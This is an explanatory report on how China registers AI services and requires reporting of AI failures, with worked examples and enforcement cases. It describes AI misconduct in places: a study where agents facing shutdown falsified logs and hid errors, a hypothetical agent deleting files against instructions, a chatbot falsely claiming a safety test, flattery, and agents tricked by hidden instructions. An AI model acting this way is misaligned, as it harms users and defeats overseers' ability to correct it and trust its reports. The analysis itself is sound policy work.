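Qian found that the lists generally don't show model updates, since they record families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, although R1 was a new kind of product for the company, one that reasons at length before answering. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi also have one entry each, despite several new versions in 2025. The CAC intended companies to report updates through the deep synthesis registry, but only a few developers did so, in 2022 and 2023.

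If a researcher discovered that the newest version of a filed chatbot misleads users about what it has done, the public entry would show when the chatbot first passed, but not whether the CAC had tested that version. The entry also would not change when the company fixed the problem. The CAC may have better records, but outsiders cannot connect a failure to an official test.

The CAC publishes some changes to existing filings. Its notice for September and October 2026 mentions one filing whose details had changed, without naming it. This was probably Apple Intelligence, which had just extended its filing to tablets and laptops, according to a headline linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If so, the CAC announced a change in which devices run a service, though it does not mention most new versions of the models.

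Qian notes that the lists also omit AI tools that companies use internally, unpublished research (including military research), specialised systems built for a single business client, and services that Chinese companies run abroad, because the rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore give an unreleased model wide access to its computers and use it to write and run the developer's software, and the model would not be listed, however capable it was.

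### Rejections, removals and failures

The CAC's notices consist of totals, a few special categories, such as services that run on phones, and a reminder to display the filing number. The November 2026 notice contains no test results, rejected applications, reasons for removing a service or failures after launch. These are also absent from the press reports and summaries of the four preceding notices, and from the public fields that Trivium China lists.

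Bit Wise confirms that the government publishes only successful filings and that nobody has good data on the others, which makes it impossible to calculate a pass rate. The closest available figure is an estimate by the technology news outlet 36Kr, which counted 305 models in China in May 2024 and found that about 45% had filed. The other 55% had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer some of them to the public. A low pass rate or a list of common reasons for sending models back would be evidence that the tests catch real problems, but either a strict test or a lenient one could produce a list of successes.

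Removals are equally hard to follow. Companies can cancel a filing, and the CAC can act against a service that breaks the rules, but its running totals reflect neither. In July 2026 the CAC said that the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. The CAC had counted only 1,586 filed services and registered applications by the end of June, so most of the 14,000 must have been something else, perhaps products that had never filed. The public totals don't show whether any filed services were among them.

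The public records have no field for failures after launch, so finding none in the register doesn't mean that the CAC hears of none. Bit Wise's research suggested that officials and AI companies stay in contact after a model goes online, much as officials do with social media platforms. Companies also have separate duties to report some failures.

### What developers publish themselves

The large Chinese developers rarely publish their own safety test results, which could make up for some of what the registers leave out. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. It found published safety evaluation results that it could match to the specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's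 *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study.

SemiAnalysis could match a safety result to the model for 31 of the 857 releases. Only nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had that result at or before launch. The other 22 results came out when people could already use the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

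The companies may have tested many of these models privately. They almost certainly did so for services that went through the generative AI filing, because the application includes a safety assessment. The study measures only what developers publish, so it cannot show how much they test. Its period also begins more than two years before the Interim Measures took effect, and its percentages weight minor variants the same as flagship models. A count limited to flagship models since 2023 might show more disclosure. But about 95% of releases had no disclosure, so outsiders usually have nothing from the developer to supplement the bare register entry.

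The 31 published results also do not necessarily concern deception or unauthorised action. A score for how often a model refuses harmful requests would presumably count as a safety result, but readers would learn little from it about what the model does when it has tools and a task.

Some test results do reach the public through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it published evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now called Z.AI), and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT's tests found high safety and security risks in Chinese models. But CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers usually cannot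 look up the filing number of a model that did badly or tell which products use it.

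## When must a failure be reported after launch?

Once a chatbot is open to the public, its provider has two main duties to report failures. Article 14 of the Interim Measures is specific to generative AI and covers illegal content and illegal use. The Incident Reporting Measures cover damage to networks, systems and data, whether or not AI caused it, and give companies a few hours to report. TC260's AI emergency response guide covers both kinds of failure in one scheme but is not legally binding. Older laws on personal data and software flaws can require further reports of the same event.

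### Illegal content and illegal use

Article 14 requires a provider to report illegal content and illegal use of its service to "the relevant competent departments". The provider must also stop the output or act against the user.

Article 14 does not name the departments that should receive a report, prescribe a form for it, or set a deadline in hours or days. Article 16 lists eight departments that supervise generative AI, including the CAC, the police, and the education and broadcasting authorities. A provider would presumably report forbidden content to the CAC and a suspected crime to the police. In the English translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the provider must "promptly" take measures such as stopping and removing the content, but it is unclear whether "promptly" also applies to the report.

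Article 14 also sets no minimum severity. Read literally, it requires a report about one illegal paragraph that one user saw. The provider of a popular chatbot would then have to file many reports, because a model can pass the safety standard even if almost 10% of its direct answers contain a listed risk. Not every listed risk is illegal, and filters catch some bad answers, but others almost certainly reach users. Providers probably don't report each one separately, although the article has no rule about which ones they may leave out.

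The duty begins when the provider discovers the content, so a provider that reviews fewer conversations will find less to report. Article 15 makes discovery more likely by requiring every provider to run a complaints channel and publish how it handles complaints and how soon it replies. Users can also complain directly to the authorities under Article 18.

Article 14 requires a report when content is illegal or a user breaks the law, whether or not the model behaved as expected. If a chatbot gives its developer a false report that it has run a safety test, the behaviour is unintended, but Article 14 does not apply because the statement is not illegal content and no user has broken the law. Article 14 would apply if a provider deliberately trained a model to write pornography, even though the model would be working as intended. Most ordinary mistakes also fall outside Article 14. The Interim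 Measures ban "false and harmful information", but on accuracy in general they only require providers to take effective measures to improve it.

### How serious an incident has to be

The Incident Reporting Measures apply to network operators. The Cybersecurity Law defines a network so broadly that companies in almost any industry are likely to qualify, according to *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Harm to systems or data from almost any cause can count as an incident if it negatively affects the country, society or the economy.

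Companies therefore depend on the grading guide attached to the Measures to decide what to report. It has four levels, and companies need not report incidents at the lowest one, "ordinary". The table shows the main thresholds for the other three, mostly as translated in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Each figure is a minimum, and reaching any one of them is normally enough to place an incident at that level.

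| Type of harm | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal information | 1 million people | 10 million people | 100 million people |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Disruption of daily life, including water, transport, medical care and shopping | 30% of a city's population, or 100,000 people | 50% of a city's population, or 1 million people | 50% of a province's population, or 10 million people |
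| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Outage of its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Outage of important government or news websites | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Illegal information on a site or platform that attackers have altered | 10,000 views or 1,000 reposts | 100,000 views or 10,000 reposts | 1 million views or 100,000 reposts |

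*Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (Huld, 2025) gives a figure of 1 million people for a "major" disruption of daily life. Morgan Lewis gives 10 million, but that is also the figure for the level above, so Huld's is more likely to be right.

The grading guide also describes each level in words, and its numbers show only what generally qualifies. A catch-all covers other incidents that pose a relatively serious threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. If attackers post illegal information on a platform, the provincial cyberspace office or the police can also declare that it has spread widely, even if it has few views.

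No numerical threshold applies to leaks of "important data", a legal category for data whose loss could endanger national security or the economy. Mayer Brown writes that any such leak counts as at least a relatively major incident. But in Morgan Lewis' translation, the leak must also threaten national security and social stability, which gives a company more room to argue that it need not report.

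Zhong Lun considers four thresholds most relevant to companies outside government and critical infrastructure: those for daily life, important data, personal information and economic loss. Many companies will rarely reach them. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide that Japan's trade promotion agency commissioned from a Beijing law firm, says Japanese companies in China are unlikely to have a reportable incident because they handle limited amounts of personal and important data. A chatbot with tens of millions of users is much more likely to have one, at least under the threshold for leaks.

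### Who has one hour and who has four

Most companies have four hours to report a failure. A one-hour deadline applies only to operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids whose failure could seriously harm the country. Press reports often wrongly give one hour as the deadline for every company.

| Who has the incident | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | What the recipient does if the incident is major or worse |
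|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The department that oversees the infrastructure's protection, and the police | Tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central government body | 2 hours | Its own cybersecurity office | Tells the national CAC within 1 hour |
| Any other network operator | 4 hours | The provincial CAC office | Tells the national CAC within 1 hour |

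The mistake may come from a draft of the rules. Cao (2023) reported in the China Daily article *Regulation aims for safer cybersecurity* that the draft gave operators one hour to report "extremely serious" cases, such as an outage of key infrastructure lasting six hours or more. The mistake may also come from the one-hour limit for a provincial office to pass a company's report upwards.

The 30-minute deadline also applies to officials. JETRO lists it as a deadline for infrastructure operators, but CBL Translations, Mayer Brown, Morgan Lewis and Huld assign it to the department that receives the operator's report.

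The reporting deadline depends on the system affected and its operator. A chatbot company will usually have four hours, while an AI system inside a power grid could come under the one-hour rule. The sources differ on whether that time runs from when the incident occurred (Huld's table) or from when it was detected (Zhong Lun). Detection is the more plausible reading, because a company has to grade an incident before it knows whether to report it, and Huld also says that assessment starts when the company becomes aware of the incident.

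### What the company reports

A full report names the organisation and the affected system. It gives the time, place, type and level of the incident, the harm so far, and what the company has done about it. It also covers how the incident may develop, its probable cause, clues for tracing its source, the company's next steps, any request for help, and how the company has secured the scene. After a ransomware attack, the company also reports the size of the ransom, the method of payment and the date.

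Four hours is often too short to find out why an incident happened. A company that cannot yet determine the cause, effects or likely course may at first send only the first two items, which identify the system and describe the incident and the response so far. The sources differ on the deadline for the rest. CBL Translations gives 24 hours after the first report, JETRO gives 72, and Mayer Brown, Huld and Zhong Lun mention no fixed number. Supplying the rest within 24 hours would satisfy every version. The company must also report important new developments as they arise.

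JETRO reproduces the official form from the reporting mini-app. The company ticks one of nine types of incident:

- malicious program
- cyberattack
- data security
- equipment or facility failure
- operation in breach of the rules
- latent security risk
- abnormal incident
- force majeure
- other.

None of these types is specific to AI, and none is for illegal content. If an AI agent damaged a system without permission, the company might tick "abnormal incident", "operation in breach of the rules" or "other". The form has no field for whether AI was involved, so officials would learn this only if the company mentioned it in a free-text field, such as the one for the preliminary cause. The form also has a box for an ordinary incident, so a company can apparently report one voluntarily.

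Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company sends a second, more thorough report through the same channel. It covers the causes, the response, the damage, who was responsible, what the company corrected, and the lessons it learned. For AI failures, the second report may be more useful than the first, because it can take weeks to work out why a model acted as it did.

The Measures encourage prompt reporting by offering leniency. Depending on the circumstances, officials may reduce or waive a penalty, but only if the company had reasonable protection in place, followed its emergency plan, effectively limited the harm and reported on time. Late, false or missing reports lead to heavier penalties if they have serious consequences. But Huld warns that a report can prompt officials to investigate whether the company broke other data or security rules, so a company with poor records may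 hesitate to report a borderline case.

The operator of the affected network must report the incident. Under Article 5, the operator must also require its security and maintenance suppliers, by contract or other means, to tell it about incidents promptly and help with the report. It is unclear whether a company that only supplies an AI model counts as such a supplier.

### The AI emergency response guide

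TC260 published its guide on 22 September 2025 to help providers of generative AI put the Interim Measures into practice. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident:

- **Content incidents** involve harmful or illegal information. The guide's examples include an AI system that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data.
- **Data incidents** include leaks, tampering, and the poisoning of training data, in which someone plants bad examples to change what a model learns.
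- **Cyberattacks** include tampering with the model and flooding a service with requests until it stops working.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories instead, including these three. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) lists the same three "among others". The guide takes its classification from GB/T 20986-2023, the general national standard for cybersecurity incidents. It therefore probably has ten categories but concentrates on three.

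A provider judges a failure's severity by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss, and the harm to society. There are four levels, and Level 1 is the most severe. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2. Level 3 is called "significant" and Level 4 "general".

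The guide divides the response into four phases. During preparation, the provider writes a plan for each type and level of incident, sets up a response team and runs drills. In the second phase, the provider monitors system traffic and the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, it grades the incident, starts the plan, contains the damage (for example by suspending the service or retraining the model), investigates, restores the service and tests it. Afterwards it reviews what happened and updates its plans and training.

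The provider reports incidents at Level 3 and above immediately and those at Level 4 through routine reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. This covers more incidents than the Incident Reporting Measures, which don't require ordinary incidents to be reported and have no category for a model that produces illegal content without being attacked.

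But the guide is not binding. It belongs to TC260's series of Practice Guides, which the foreword to a later guide describes as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. A provider that ignored the reporting steps would therefore break the law only if it also breached a binding rule, such as Article 14. The guide may still matter indirectly, because leniency under the Incident Reporting Measures depends partly on following an emergency plan. A provider that based its plan on TC260's model would have a good argument that the plan was adequate.

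*TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (Trivium China, 2025) emphasizes content in its headline but notes that the guide covers other risks too. AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control in the guide. An agent that acted without permission would have to be classified under one of the existing categories, probably for the damage it did to data.

### Personal data, industry rules and software flaws

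Another law may still require a company to report a failure that falls below the CAC's thresholds. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies when personal information is or may be leaked, altered or lost, however few people are affected. The company must tell the authorities and the people affected what information is involved, the cause and possible harm, what the company has done, what people can do to protect themselves, and how to contact it. The company may skip notifying individuals if its measures effectively prevent harm, but the authorities can order it to notify them anyway.

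The Data Security Law also requires companies to tell users and the authorities about data security incidents. For industry, telecommunications and radio, the industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents, in force since 1 November 2024, adds its own four levels. It probably covers many AI developers, as software companies generally fall under the ministry. A company that judges an incident to be at least "relatively large" must report immediately to the local industry regulator. The thresholds include:

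- personal information of 1 million people
- sensitive personal information of 100,000 people
- direct economic loss of 50 million yuan.

The plan's loss threshold is ten times the CAC's, but the plan is stricter in other ways. It covers the destruction of data as well as leaks, and a company must also report if it thinks a relatively large incident may happen.

Software vulnerabilities have a separate rule. The general incident article of the Cybersecurity Law, as quoted in the Beijing police's penalty standards, requires network operators to fix vulnerabilities promptly but to report only when an event endangers cybersecurity. Suppliers of network products and services must also report flaws they discover, and Huld lists fines for failing to report or remedy vulnerabilities. A bug that let strangers read a user's conversations with a chatbot would clearly count as a vulnerability. It is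 less clear whether a model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a web page would count, although attackers could exploit it in much the same way.

### Example: a chatbot leaks the records of 1.2 million people

Suppose a chatbot company discovers at 9 a.m. that intruders have copied the names, phone numbers and conversations of 1.2 million users. The leak is "relatively major" under the Incident Reporting Measures because it affects at least 1 million people but fewer than 10 million. The company must report to its provincial CAC office by 1 p.m. If the intruders had taken the data from critical infrastructure, the operator would have to report to the responsible department and the police by 10 a.m.

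The company should also report the intrusion to the police promptly, because it looks like a crime. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the company must notify the authorities and the affected users, and it could hardly claim to have prevented all harm once strangers have the data.

If the industry ministry's plan applies, the company must also report immediately to the local industry regulator. The plan classes the leak as "relatively large", or as "major" if the conversations include sensitive information, such as medical details, about at least 1 million of the users. The company would then have to send that regulator a summary within five working days of the end of the emergency, whereas the CAC allows 30 days. TC260's guide would also call for immediate reporting, and it gives a mass leak of sensitive data as an example of a Level 2 incident.

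The CAC's threshold is based on the number of people affected, so a leak of 1.2 million conversations from 300,000 users would not reach it. The company might still have to report the leak to the CAC for another reason, such as a direct loss of 5 million yuan. The CAC would grade the leak the same way if the chatbot had revealed the data in its answers, but Article 14 might then apply too, because text that violates someone's privacy is arguably illegal content.

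### Example: a chatbot produces banned political content

If a chatbot answers a user's question about a protest with a paragraph calling for the overthrow of the state, Article 14 applies as soon as the provider discovers it. The provider must stop and remove the output, correct the model and report the incident, most likely to the CAC. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to determine a severity level, and it sets no deadline in hours. If the user was trying to produce illegal propaganda, the provider must also act against the user, keep the records and report the misuse.

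The Incident Reporting Measures probably do not apply when a model writes something illegal but no network, system or data is harmed. The grading guide mentions illegal information only where attackers have altered a website or platform. A user who cleverly rewords a forbidden request has probably not altered either.

The answer changes if a hacker rewrites the chatbot's hidden instructions so that it shows the same paragraph to everyone, because this case, unlike the first, involves an attack on a system. Once 10,000 people have viewed the paragraph, the incident is relatively major and the company must report it to the provincial CAC office within four hours, in addition to its duty under Article 14.

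Under TC260's guide, a single paragraph seen by one person and a mass campaign that threatened national security would both be content incidents. The paragraph would probably be Level 4 and go into routine reporting, while the campaign would be Level 1.

### Example: an agent deletes a customer's files against instructions

Suppose a business tells an AI agent to tidy a folder without deleting anything. The agent deletes the whole folder, and the business has no backup. Article 14 does not apply, because the agent produced no illegal content and the business did nothing illegal.

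The event may count as a cybersecurity incident, since a software defect has plausibly harmed data. If the files cost 40,000 yuan to recreate and nobody else is affected, the incident is ordinary at most, and the operator of the affected system does not have to report it to the CAC. If the loss reaches 5 million yuan, the incident is relatively major and the operator has four hours to report it. The deadline is one hour if the system was critical infrastructure and the deletion stopped it completely for 10 minutes. The agent's failure to follow instructions does not affect the incident's level.

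Deleted personal information is harder to classify. The CAC's threshold of 1 million people applies to leaks, and deletion exposes no data. The grading guide also covers the loss of a "relatively large" amount of personal information, without giving a number, but only if the loss poses a significant threat to national security and social stability. The industry ministry's plan is clearer: if the files held personal information on 1.2 million people, destroying them would probably count as a relatively large incident, which the company must report immediately. The Personal Information Protection Law could require notice to the authorities even if the files covered only a few people, because it includes lost data.

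If the agent was running on the customer's own servers, the customer would normally report to the CAC, and the developer might have no duty to do so. Small failures with a common cause could then go unreported. Suppose the same agent deletes files at ten unrelated companies over several months, costing each company 1 million yuan. The total loss is 10 million yuan, twice the threshold, but each company would have a separate incident below it. Unless another threshold or law applied, none of the ten would have to report, and the developer could be the only one to know that the failures were connected.

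## What have the incident reports produced so far?

The incident reports have produced almost nothing the public can see. By early December 2026, thirteen months after the Incident Reporting Measures took effect, neither the CAC nor the police appeared to have published a count of the reports they received, a summary of any report, or any of the reviews that companies must submit after resolving an incident. The clearest results are two penalties for organisations that failed to report, and neither case involved AI.

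Officials have published other material about AI failures, including inspection findings and warnings about AI agents. None of it cites incident reports as its source.

### Two penalties for failing to report

The CAC described one of the penalties in a notice of ten enforcement cases, which the state news agency's website carried as *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (新华网, 2026). An electronics company in Shanghai had used a weak administrator password for its website since 2020. In April 2026 attackers got in and planted malicious code, and searches for the site's content then returned large amounts of illegal material. The company did not promptly start its emergency plan, repair the damage or tell the authorities, and the local CAC office fined it.

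Two days later, the Ministry of Public Security published ten cases of its own. 新华网's *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作* (2026) describes one from Nanchang, in which criminals misused the text-message function of a small app run by a credit centre to send more than 140,000 gambling messages to over 70,000 phone numbers. Police discovered this in January 2026. The centre had not started its emergency plan or reported the incident as required, so the police punished both the centre and the manager responsible.

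Neither notice names the Incident Reporting Measures, gives the incident's severity level or mentions a deadline in hours. The Measures contain no specific penalties, as Mayer Brown points out, so officials have to punish a failure to report under the Cybersecurity Law or another existing law. The two cases therefore confirm that failing to report can be punished, but they don't show how strictly officials apply the four-hour limit.

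The police published three more sets of cases that autumn. 央广网's *涉及重要网络系统和数据安全 3起典型案例公布* (2026) and 新华网's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026) cover organisations with poor security, and 中国网's *公安部网安局发布依法严厉打击黑客犯罪10起典型案例* (2026) covers hacking and related crimes.

| Notice in 2026 | Cases | Organisation failed to report | Case concerns AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC, 15 September | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Police, 17 September | 10 | 1 | 0 |
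| Police, 31 October | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Police, 25 November | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Police, 30 November (hacking) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 2 | 3 |

No case in the table involves both AI and a missing report.

The police cases of 17 September, which 新京报's *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) printed in full, also show how officials learn of problems. Police found five of the ten through their own work or inspections. They received leads on four others, at least three of them from other government departments. The remaining case began with a call from someone whose home server had stopped responding. The notice does not describe any case as starting with a report from the organisation that police then punished, though a lead from another department could have started with such a report.

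Penalty notices are poor evidence about companies that did report, because prompt reporting can earn leniency and a well-handled incident may leave no public trace. The published cases are also a tiny selection of the total. Between January and mid-September 2026, police handled 38,000 administrative cases over neglected duties to protect networks, data or personal information, but they did not say how many involved a failure to report an incident.

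The closest thing to published lessons is the advice police attach to their own cases. A company in Quanzhou, for example, left a telephone system online after testing it, and attackers took it over and used it to make calls. The police warned other companies not to assume that test systems carry no risk. In the same notice, they told organisations that suffer a leak or intrusion to disconnect the system, preserve evidence and logs, and report to the local police at once.

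### What the police found by inspecting AI services

The most substantial official finding about AI companies came from inspections. During 2026 the police checked AI models and services that had completed a filing or registration. 每经网's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports the police cybersecurity bureau's summary of the results, issued on 6 December. The bureau found that most operators still concentrated their protective resources on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable controls over the models' output and over the movement and use of data. It also complained about companies that bought security equipment without using it and wrote rules that nobody followed.

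The bureau warned that filing is required to enter the market but does not prove that a service is safe. A company that builds on someone else's filed model must still complete its own registration and safety assessment. This seems stricter than Guangzhou's guide, which does not require a safety assessment report with a registration.

The summary doesn't include the number of services inspected, the names of companies or any particular failure. But it is relevant to reporting because Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider to report only the illegal content it discovers. If the bureau is right about most operators, even honest companies are probably missing some illegal content.

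### Did companies file no reports, or did nobody publish them?

The lack of published AI incident reports could mean that AI companies have filed none, that officials have received reports and kept them confidential, or that companies have filed them under a heading other than AI. The explanation could differ by the kind of failure.

Plausibly, few or no AI companies have reported under the Incident Reporting Measures. Companies normally have to report a leak of personal information only if it affects at least a million people, and the data losses in the published cases look much smaller. Thieves took about 2,400 internal documents from a company in Anhui, and staff at a medical institution in Zhangzhou copied about 1,800 work records to a poorly protected computer. The Shanghai and Nanchang cases also show that some organisations fail to report when they should.

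Article 14 is much more likely to have produced reports, because it has no minimum severity. If there were none, every provider would have had to find no illegal content or misuse for more than three years, or break the law by not reporting what it found. Some reports very probably exist, but nothing has been published on their number or subject.

Confidentiality would explain why the public has not seen the reports. Mayer Brown's account of the Incident Reporting Measures describes how reports move up through the government but mentions no step for publishing them. A newer data security rule works in a similar way. Since 20 August 2026, it has required organisations that handle important data to assess their risks every year and send the report to their regulator. The CAC compiles these reports and shares them with the telecommunications, police and state security authorities, according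 to 新华网's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026). These risk assessments don't show how many incidents occur, but the arrangement suggests that the CAC treats such material as information for the government.

Officials publish totals for other parts of their work, but not for incident reports. Authorities and major platforms handled more than 200 million complaints from internet users in 2025, according to 王's *为什么网络空间也需要一个“110”？* (2026). Local CAC offices fined 521 operators in the same year, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). Incident reports should be easier to count than complaints because they go to a limited number of offices, so officials seem more likely to have chosen not to publish a total than to have been unable to produce one. But they could have reasons to withhold either a large or a small number, so the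 lack of a published total doesn't indicate how many reports there have been.

There is also good reason to think that some AI failures enter the system under other names. The CAC's incident form has no field for AI, and it is only one of several channels. The law firm 汉坤 (2026), known in English as Han Kun, lists three others:

- the local police, for break-ins and other suspected crimes
- the industry ministry's platform for vulnerabilities in network products
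- financial regulators, whose rules can be stricter than the CAC's.

Suppose an attacker tricks a bank's AI agent into handing over passwords. The bank might report a crime or a financial-sector incident, and the software's supplier might report a vulnerability. An official who searched the records for AI incidents could miss all of these reports.

The police already publish AI-related cases in this way. They had solved more than 11,000 online rumour cases in 2026 by mid-September, according to *公安部：今年已侦办网络违法犯罪案件3.6万余起* (何, 2026). The announcement mentions AI-generated stories as one kind of rumour but does not count them separately. This is evidence of how the police present cases to the public, but companies may use different categories when they report incidents.

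Members of the public do have a special section for AI complaints, which the CAC's complaints centre opened in June 2026. 新华网's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026) lists its 14 types of problem, including unfiled models, missing labels, weak safety filters, poisoned data, false information, impersonation and harm to minors. None is specifically for a model that deceives its user or acts without permission, so someone with that complaint would probably have to choose the general category for AI products and applications that break the rules. These complaints also come from outside the company, so they cannot replace an account by people who can inspect the model and its logs.

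### How four failures became public

Official reports are not available, so the next best evidence is how known failures of Chinese AI services became public. In the four cases below, the public learned of the problem from outside researchers, the police or the CAC.

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database, and then published the discovery. The Incident Reporting Measures took effect months later. Under the current rules, the number of log entries would not determine whether DeepSeek had to report. Officials would need to know how many people were affected and decide whether an open database is a leak if nobody can show that a stranger copied the data.

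**Stolen AI computing power.** Police in Mianyang, in Sichuan province, caught a gang that had broken into companies' AI servers, taken the access keys and sold them. The police published the case on 30 November 2026 as illegal control of a computer system, and had taken measures against nine suspects by then. They did not name the victims or say whether any had reported the break-in, so a company's report may have started the investigation.

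The CAC found a small app in Sichuan that offered AI chat and image generation but did not label the results. The operator also had not met the requirements for a safety assessment. The CAC ordered the app offline and included it in the 15 September notice.

**Two unassessed chatbot sites.** The same notice describes a company in Jiangsu that ran two websites that gave access to several large models. The company received a warning because it had not carried out the required safety assessment. The CAC says only that the sites posed a risk to content security and does not mention any harmful answers.

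The last two cases are failures to follow the rules, and neither notice describes an accident. The police case concerns human thieves. Only the DeepSeek case involves a serious technical failure by a developer, and it became public because Wiz chose to investigate and publish its findings.

Four cases cannot represent every failure of Chinese AI services, and these four are the kind that outsiders can find. An outsider can come across an open database or a missing label, but if a model falsifies the record of what it did inside a company's systems, the company may be the only one able to notice.

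Evidence of that kind of behaviour has come mainly from academic experiments. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a study by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile. They put ten leading models in situations where an agent could complete its task only by doing something harmful, and eight misbehaved in more than 65% of tests. When shutdown seemed possible, an agent would falsify logs and hide errors to keep running. The dilemmas were artificial, but the study shows that findings about alignment-relevant failures can reach the public in China without mandatory reporting.

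### The warnings about OpenClaw

OpenClaw is open-source software that lets an AI model act on a user's computer, for example by opening files, sending messages and running programs. It attracted a surge of attention in China in early 2026, and cybersecurity authorities there responded with what Concordia AI calls "multiple ad-hoc warnings". In late March CNCERT, the national internet emergency centre, published a guide to using the software safely, according to the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

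These warnings are the closest thing to a public safety bulletin about AI agents that the Chinese system has produced, but it is unclear whether they drew on incident reports. Concordia AI's newsletter attributes them to the surge of attention and does not mention incident reports. CNCERT runs two of the reporting channels, so it could have used reports from them. It could also have written the warnings without them, because OpenClaw's code is public and CNCERT's staff could study it for weaknesses and read what security researchers elsewhere had published.

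The thresholds make it less likely that company reports played a large part. If someone running OpenClaw at home loses a folder of photographs, the loss is far too small to be reportable, and thousands of such losses would normally still count as separate events, each below the threshold.

The police have another way to turn private information into public warnings. The Ministry of Public Security leads a national mechanism for sharing cybersecurity information between government departments and important industries, and it publishes alerts through the mechanism's social media account. An alert could therefore draw on an incident report without mentioning the company or the original failure. The alert would still benefit users, but outsiders could not tell whether the reporting duty had given officials any information that their own monitoring would have missed.

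### What developers say about their own reporting

Chinese developers have said little about how they report incidents. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what eight developers, three of them Chinese, disclosed about serious incidents and contact with governments.

The comparison lists only legal duties for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, under Article 14 and the deep synthesis provisions. It contains nothing from either company about who decides what to report or how many reports the company has made. The institute notes that Article 14 is not directly tied to catastrophic events or the risks of the most advanced models.

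Z.ai gave more detail in its answers to the institute's survey. It said it could roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and could quickly restrict abilities such as web browsing. It had tested both within the past year and held at least one full emergency drill. It also had a written plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for starting a response, a named commander and staff on call around the clock.

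In its answers, Z.ai said it had a 24-hour protocol for communicating with the government and specific contacts at the relevant agencies for particular areas of risk, such as biology and cybersecurity. These arrangements go beyond removing illegal content. But this is Z.ai's own account of its preparations, and it did not say whether it has ever used the protocol to report a real incident.

The five Western companies in the comparison also did poorly, as the institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had voluntarily published descriptions of how people tried to misuse their models. The institute listed no similar publications from the three Chinese developers.

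OpenAI had also explained publicly why it withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Article 14 would not have required a Chinese provider to report the same problem, so the public would have depended on the company choosing to explain what went wrong.

The institute made this comparison in the month the Incident Reporting Measures took effect. The comparison is therefore a baseline, and it cannot show whether the Measures have since changed what Chinese companies do.

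### Why international databases cannot replace official data

International databases of AI incidents cover China, but they mostly collect press reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into "incidents", in which AI has caused harm, and "hazards", in which it could. One entry on China, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*, covers a speech in which Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that humanity could lose control of AI if governments regulated it too late. The monitor classes this as a hazard because the speech discusses a credible future risk, and it marks the entry's summary and explanation as AI-generated.

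The entry is reasonable under the OECD's definition, but it shows why a count of Chinese entries would be a poor measure of Chinese AI failures. The count includes a widely reported speech even though no AI system malfunctioned, and it omits a leak that a company reported only to its provincial CAC office, because no journalist has written about it. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection that accepts submissions from anyone, also relies heavily on press coverage.

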